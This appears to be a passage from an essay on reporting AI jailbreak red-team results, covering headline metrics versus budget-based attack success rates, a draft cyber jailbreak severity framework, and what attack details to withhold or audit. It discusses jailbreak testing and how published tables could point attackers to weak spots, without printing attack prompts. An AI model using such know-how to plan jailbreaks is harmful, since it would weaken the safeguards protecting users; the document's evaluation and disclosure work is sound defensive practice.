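OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. The card has separate evaluations for fixed jailbreaks and for conversations over several turns. A summary could keep the broad claim and add the success rates and attempt limits from each evaluation, so readers could see whether the improvement held in both.

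### One headline number or several?

People have good reasons to want a single number. Leaderboards rank models, release decisions are yes or no, and few readers will study a table for each of 50 models. If the red team doesn't supply one, a journalist or sales team may make their own by averaging whatever rates they find. A number from the red team, with its assumptions stated, would often be better.

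Anthropic has proposed a draft framework that gives each cyber jailbreak a single severity level, so that developers and governments can discuss severity in consistent terms. The framework scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily attackers can obtain it. The sum of these scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

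The framework assigns CJS-0 to any jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, whatever its other scores, so a useless technique can't be rated serious just because it is easy to find. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if the formula seems to understate the risk, but they can't lower it.

The level still leaves out information that a defender needs. None of the four scores measures how likely the defender is to notice the attack, so a technique that filters flag every time can get the same level as one they never flag. The level also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but every scanner detects it today, so the same jailbreak now gets CJS-0.

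A single number is most defensible when the question is narrow. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure is useful for judging whether Anthropic stopped that technique, but it doesn't mean that the classifier blocks 99% of all jailbreaks. Even with this technique, an attacker who kept trying might get through.

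A single number also works for regression testing, where a developer reruns the same attacks on each new version, and for comparisons in which one defence is at least as safe as the other at every budget. OpenAI makes a similar comparison on two measures of behaviour when it describes GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" on GPT-5.6 Sol in responding safely to harmful requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones. Readers can check this claim with four rates, two for each model, without weighting one goal against the other.

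The metric used for a release decision should match the harm the developer wants to prevent. Suppose a developer releases any system whose hypervolume, expressed as the average attack success rate over budgets up to $100, is below 40%. Defence X passes at 39.0%, although an attacker with $80 succeeds on 90% of requests. If the developer mainly fears a well-funded attacker, the rule should limit the success rate of an attacker with that budget.

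Developers can also aim just past a public threshold. If the developer of Defence X made the $80 attack cost $101, X's hypervolume would fall from 39.0% to 27.0%, and the attack success rate at $100 would fall from 90% to 30%. An attacker would have to pay only $21 more to get the same 90% success rate as before. A leaderboard that showed attack success at $50, $100 and $200 would reveal this, and three columns are hardly more work to read than one. Gray Swan's benchmark already gives three figures per model, for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

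A robustness claim needs several numbers when the leading defence changes with the budget, when readers face different attackers, or when defences come from different developers. A leaderboard can still sort by one column in those cases, as long as it states the budget and lets readers sort by other columns.

### What should a red team withhold?

A red team's full results include working attacks, so publishing everything could help the people the defence is meant to stop. The team should normally withhold the prompts, templates and search software that produced successful attacks, along with the harmful responses, but it can send these privately to the developer. Anthropic, for example, accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

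Publishing an attack can make it more dangerous. Anthropic's draft framework gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Waiting to publish until the developer has fixed the flaw reduces the danger, but some flaws take a long time to fix, and other companies' models may share them.

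Attackers can learn where to look from a table even if it contains no prompts. An attacker would learn from the specimen that $40 per request is enough for 70% success against Defence Y. If the table also named the method and setting, they could skip most of the search. The team can replace the method and setting names with codes and broad classes, such as "automated search" or "fixed template". It should keep the costs and success rates, because readers can't check the claim without them. If publishing even these figures would be dangerous, it can give ranges instead or delay publication.

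Readers can check much of the analysis from a file with one row per attempt, giving a code for the setting, a number for the request, whether the attempt succeeded, whether a filter flagged it and what it cost. They could recompute the front, try another cost limit, bootstrap the differences and count successes that escaped a flag, all without seeing a prompt. Each request should keep the same number across settings so that readers can see which attacks work on the same requests. The team should leave out the topic of each request if it would point attackers to a weak area.

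Such a file lets readers check the calculations, but they still have to trust the rows themselves. An independent auditor, such as a government institute, could compare a random sample of rows with the original transcripts. If the auditor rereads 60 randomly chosen recorded successes and finds no mistakes, the share of false successes is probably below 5%. The auditor should sample failures too, because a judge that misses harmful responses makes a defence look safer than it is.

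A cryptographic hash can help show that nobody changed the evidence later. It is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any edit to the file changes the code. The team could publish hashes of its test plan before testing and of its transcripts afterwards, then give the files only to the auditor. A hash can't reveal runs the team left out, so the auditor also needs billing records or server logs to confirm the number of attempts.

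Anthropic tried a related check on the alignment section of its September card. It gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The model reported that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about what the card included and left out, and they covered two outside observations that appeared only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe them. A reviewer with internal access can find this kind of omission, but a company's own model is a weak substitute for an independent auditor.

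The team should also state what kinds of information it has removed and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions. In a red-team report, it would be useful to give the number of withheld settings and state whether the published success rates include them. If the team withheld its strongest attack and left it out of the rates, readers would think the defence was safer than the team knew it to be.
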